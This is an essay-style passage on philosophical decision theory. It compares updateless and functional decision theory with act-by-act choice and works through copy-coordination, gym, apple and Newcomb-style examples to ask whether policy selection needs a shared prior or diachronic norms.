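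Each copy would choose correctly if copy 1 believed that copy 2 would choose B, and copy 2 believed that copy 1 would choose A. But nothing in the problem supports these beliefs over the opposite ones, so whoever supplied them would have solved the problem for the agent.

Choosing act by act can fail even without a tie. Suppose the copies get $10 each if both choose A, $20 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If each expects the other to choose A, then A is the better act for each, so they get $10 each instead of $20. When the copies want the same thing, neither can do better by abandoning the best policy alone, but the same can be true of a worse policy, such as choosing A here.

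### One policy for every instance

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the corrected algorithm formally. Before it uses any input, the algorithm goes through every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

E is a way the world might run, U(E) is its value, and M(f, E) is the probability the algorithm gives to E if it implements the mapping f. The algorithm finds the mapping f* that maximizes the sum of M(f, E)U(E) over all E. When it receives an input X, it returns f*(X).

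In Dai's example, the mappings "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are both worth 20. Both copies do the same calculation, and if they break the tie alphabetically, both arrive at "A on 1, B on 2". Copy 1 then chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. They have to break the tie the same way, because if each tossed her own coin to choose between the mappings, they would fail half the time.

An agent can choose for observations she hasn't made because the calculation of f* doesn't use her number. Both copies therefore compute the same function on the same input, so step 3 applies. Copy 1 settles a single output, f*, and both acts follow from it.

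But this is true only of agents who decide this way. An agent who reasons directly from her number to an act never computes f* and has no such output to settle. Policy choice is therefore a further way of deciding that does not follow from steps 1 to 4, and it helps only if the other instances use it too. Copy 1 can believe on present evidence that they do, because she knows the other agent is a copy of her. She then expects copy 2 to choose B, so A is the better act by her own current beliefs.

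The copies' numbers don't tell them anything about the world that would change the value of a policy. Other observations do. Suppose each copy must go to the beach or the museum. They win $100 if they go to the same place and it suits the weather, $50 if they go to the same place and it doesn't, and nothing if they go to different places. Rain and sun are equally likely. Each copy sees her own forecast, which is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other's. By the prior, the policies are worth:

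Always go to the beach: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75

Follow your own forecast: 0.64 × 100 + 0.04 × 50 = 66

Always going to the museum is also worth 75, so suppose the copies break the tie in favour of the beach. Now suppose each copy conditions on her forecast before choosing a policy. A copy whose forecast is for rain thinks rain is 80 per cent likely, so "always go to the museum" is worth 90 to her and "always go to the beach" is worth 60. A copy whose forecast is for sun ranks them the other way round. Each carries out her chosen policy and so follows her forecast, and the average drops to 66. The copies run the same algorithm but choose different policies because they start from different probabilities.

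The copies therefore need a common prior as well as a common algorithm. Here, a copy who expects rain still has good reason to go to the beach. If she knows that the other copy will be there, going is worth $60 to her and going to the museum is worth nothing. In transparent Newcomb and in the coin case, the agent's present evidence gives her no such reason.

### Today's choice and next week's

The instances can also be one person at different times. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who would value getting fit at $1,000,000 but hates exercise so much that skipping a visit to the gym is worth $1,000 to her. Getting fit takes a few dozen visits. They say that a causal decision theorist will always skip, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient for her later selves to go. A functional decision theorist notices that next week's decision resembles today's. If they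 don't differ in any relevant way, she should assume that she will keep going if she goes today and keep skipping if she skips. With 36 visits, her options are worth:

Go: 1,000,000

Skip: 36 × 1,000 = 36,000

This reasoning doesn't use any norm that links her to her later selves. She predicts their choices as she would predict the choice of a twin in another room, which Hedden would allow. She makes no resolution, and next week's self has no obligation to her. If that self skips, today's agent was mistaken about how alike they were, but neither was irrational for that reason.

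The example separates the theories less cleanly than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Suppose she needs exactly 36 visits and has exactly 36 weeks. After 35 visits, even a causal decision theorist will go, because one more visit costs $1,000 and gains $1,000,000. If she foresees this, she will also go in week 35, and so on back to the first week, as long as she trusts her later selves to share her aims. Subjunctive dependence matters more if she can always start later. A causal decision theorist who expects to start next week gains $1,000 by waiting, and when next week comes she can reason the same way. A functional decision theorist supposes that if her function returns "start next week" now, it will return it every week and she will never get fit.

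Because of memory, the argument also links an agent at a single moment to her later choices more easily than to her earlier ones. Today's agent doesn't know what her later selves will do, so she can let their choices vary with hers without setting aside anything she has observed. A later self remembers the earlier visits, and if she conditions on them, she can suppose that she skips today and still has all those visits behind her, just as the agent facing a full box can suppose that she takes both boxes and the million is still there.

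Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which choosing act by act leads to a bad outcome. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve within two minutes, first half the apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its fraction of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10. If she treats her choices as independent, each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

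If Eve treated every offer as the same input, she would compare −9 with 0 and refuse everything. To do better, she has to give different answers to different offers, for example by taking the first 100 pieces and then stopping. This is worth 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰, but taking 101 pieces is worth slightly more, so no policy is best. Eve has to settle for one that is good enough, and it has to be the same one at every offer. Otherwise her self at the 101st offer may decide that 200 pieces is a better stopping point, and her self at the 201st may decide on 300.

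Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's fate on her inability to bind herself, not on standard decision theory. Meacham replies that an Eve who could bind herself would have more options and so would face a different problem. He proposes rules under which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do, even if she never had the chance. Unlike resolute choice, these rules don't require her to have made a plan.

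### Later selves with different evidence or values

Next week's input may differ from today's. The agent may have caught a cold, read that exercise is less useful than she thought, or lost interest in getting fit. Suppose that each of the 35 later decisions follows today's with probability c, independently of the others, and that a self who doesn't follow it skips. Suppose also that she needs all 36 visits. Going today is then better only if

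1,000,000 × c³⁵ > 35,000 × c + 1,000

This requires c to be above about 0.91. If c is 0.8, the probability that all 35 later selves follow her is only 0.04 per cent. In Newcomb's problem, a link to one prediction was strong enough at 0.1 per cent. Here the agent relies on many links at once, so each must be much stronger. If she could miss some visits and still get fit, c could be lower.

An agent who chooses a whole policy can easily overlook how weak these links are. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best policy is to go to the bar and not drink. Meacham acknowledges that she should therefore go according to his rules, but stay at home according to ordinary evidential decision theory. If she goes for this reason, she wrongly counts her later abstinence as part of what she is choosing now.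 If she will decide in some other way at the bar, today's calculation doesn't settle what she does there. A defender of subjunctive dependence can avoid the mistake by letting the agent choose only for instances that share her calculation, but the agent then has fewer later acts to choose.

A change of values causes a similar problem. Another of Meacham's agents now cares about the happiness of all sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. By her present values, the best policy is to help others throughout her life. Her later self will choose a different policy if she uses her own values, so the two selves won't share one. If she had to use the earlier values instead, she would be acting against her own preferences, which was the difficulty with resolute choice. The argument from controlling an algorithm supports cooperation between selves only if they already decide in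 much the same way.

### Whether the formula is synchronic

Even selves with the same values may choose different policies if they start from different priors, as the copies with different forecasts did. This leaves open whether a theory can require them to use the same prior without relying on a diachronic norm.

Meacham's two versions of his theory help to answer it. He calls a policy that covers every decision problem a comprehensive strategy, CS. In the simpler version, an agent ranks strategies by

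Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where w is a possible world, ic(w : CS) is the initial probability she gave to w on the supposition that she follows CS, and iu is her initial utility function. What she ought to do now therefore depends directly on what she believed and wanted in the past. This is a diachronic norm of the kind that Hedden rejects.

In the other version, she uses her present utilities, u, and her present beliefs, cr, about what her initial probabilities may have been:

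Σ cr(ic) × Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

Suppose she now thinks it 70 per cent likely that her initial probability for rain was 0.5 and 30 per cent likely that it was 0.9. She then evaluates policies as if rain had a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. Every quantity in this formula describes her present state, so a time-slice can do the whole calculation. The same is true of the FDT formula, whose inputs are the agent's present graph, her observations and a set of probabilities available to her now.

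However, it is easy to give a rule this form. The diachronic norm "do what you promised" can be restated as "do what you now believe you promised," which refers only to present beliefs. Someone who denies that past promises bind us will want to know why a present belief about one should matter. Likewise, an agent who knows what her initial probabilities were still needs a reason to act on them.

Meacham considers the complaint that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current probabilities, not her initial ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility in the standard way, the complaint assumes his theory is wrong. If it means following his theory, the agent is already being reasonable. He thinks we are justified in accepting the theory to the extent that its recommendations are intuitively correct. But he counts taking one box when both are transparent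 among its counterintuitive consequences, while Yudkowsky and Soares count it as a success for FDT. Appeals to intuitions about cases are therefore unlikely to persuade anyone to accept the theory who doesn't already want to leave the $1,000.

### Where a shared prior could come from

The agent might use her initial beliefs because she ought to keep them for choosing policies, even after her evidence has changed. This would give all her later selves the same prior, but only by relying on an irreducible diachronic norm. Meacham also finds it arbitrary to favour a person's first probabilities over, say, her last.

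One of his examples shows how demanding such a norm could be. An agent knows that a coin has landed heads and that she will forget this before she can bet on it. She wants her later self to bet on heads. If the later self ought to act on the earlier one's beliefs, she ought to bet on heads, although she cannot know this and both sides seem equally likely to her. She could reason perfectly from everything in her mind and still break the norm.

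At least one presentation of UDT relies on agreement between selves. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an introductory page on LessWrong, motivates the theory with the problem of dynamic inconsistency, in which a person's desires at different times conflict. For example, someone might set an alarm in the evening and keep snoozing it in the morning. Hedden sees nothing irrational in such conflicts, so he wouldn't accept them as a reason to keep an old prior.

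A more promising idea is that evidence alone determines the prior. Ordinary conditioning ties an agent's new probabilities to her old ones, so Hedden replaces it with a synchronic rule:

P(H) = P*(H | E)

P is what she should believe now, E is all the evidence she has now, and P* is the one probability function that would be rational without any evidence. If she gains evidence and loses none, her beliefs change as they would by conditioning, although no rule links her earlier and later selves. If she loses evidence, this rule and conditioning can give different results, which is why Hedden's traveller should become unsure of her route once she enters the city.

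A defender of UDT could use P* to choose policies. Every time-slice of the agent would then have the same prior, and none would have to defer to another. Meacham prefers this reading of the initial probabilities in his formulas, but adds that philosophers disagree about whether those probabilities are the same for everyone.

Hedden's rule needs the priors to be the same, because it assumes that any body of evidence permits only one rational response. Many philosophers reject this thesis. Two careful historians might read the same documents and reasonably differ about how likely it is that a king was murdered. Suppose one of the copies choosing between the beach and the museum starts with a probability of 0.45 for rain and the other with 0.55, and both priors are permissible. One always goes to the beach and the other always goes to the museum, so they never win anything, even though their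 priors differ only slightly and neither has broken a synchronic norm. We could require a person to stick to whichever permissible prior she started with, but that would bring back a diachronic norm.

If evidence does fix a single prior, that prior is the same for everyone. Meacham sketches a theory in which such a prior determines one combination of policies for all possible agents, and each agent does her part. Someone who treats her later selves as other people has no obvious reason to coordinate only with them. The defence would then recommend much more than updateless choice within one life.

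This prior might also be useless when a fact of arithmetic determines the coin's outcome. Probability functions ordinarily give logical truths a probability of 1, so P* would already settle every digit of pi. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) likewise argues that a prior which gives weight to impossible hypotheses needs a justification.

The larger difficulty is that Hedden uses P* together with the agent's evidence to determine what she should believe, and she then acts on those beliefs. An updateless agent instead acts on P* without taking her evidence into account. Even if there is only one rational prior, that gives someone looking at a full box no reason to ignore what she sees.

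Finally, the prior could be part of how the agent works. A program like Dai's S can carry its prior in its code, so that every instance starts from the same probabilities. This is a causal fact, not a norm, and each instance can know it. This is enough in Dai's example and the beach example, because each agent knows that the other will use the prior, which makes it best for her to use it too.

A built-in disposition to follow the policy is not enough when the policy requires an act that looks bad on the agent's present evidence. The disposition would explain why she leaves the $1,000 in front of her, but it wouldn't give her a reason to, and it doesn't help someone who lacks it. *Disentangling four motivations* starts from this problem. It looks for non-circular reasons for someone who wasn't born a perfect updateless agent to act like one, since the updateless act is, roughly by definition,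 bad by one's current lights.

One answer in the post is that a person can give herself the disposition. An agent who follows some theory X can make a general commitment to act in whatever way X now recommends committing to, which turns her into what the post calls "Son of X". Making the commitment is an ordinary act with good expected results, so it needs no diachronic norm. But the commitment covers only what she didn't know when she made it, and it doesn't help someone who was "born into" the problem.

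The results also depend on X. Suppose Omega predicts her choice, she then makes the commitment, and Omega then asks for the $100. Son of CDT refuses, because the commitment can't have caused the earlier prediction. Son of EDT can still pay, because the commitment was evidence about what Omega had predicted. The argument from controlling an algorithm was supposed to make these differences in timing irrelevant.

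A disposition must also last if later selves are to share it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketch some basic results for several versions of UDT. Such results could help an agent predict whether her later selves will use the same prior, but they wouldn't show that those selves ought to use it.

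A reader of *Disentangling four motivations* suggests that, instead of relying on a single prior, instances with different beliefs could negotiate limited agreements, as separate traders do. For example, an agent who knows that a digit of pi is odd could bargain with a hypothetical agent who knows that it is even, through a third who doesn't know which it is. The third agent takes both possibilities seriously, and the other two take the third agent seriously. This fits well with treating time-slices as separate parties, since each can bargain from her own present beliefs. But the agent who knows the digit is odd would still need a reason to give weight to someone whose ignorance she no longer shares.
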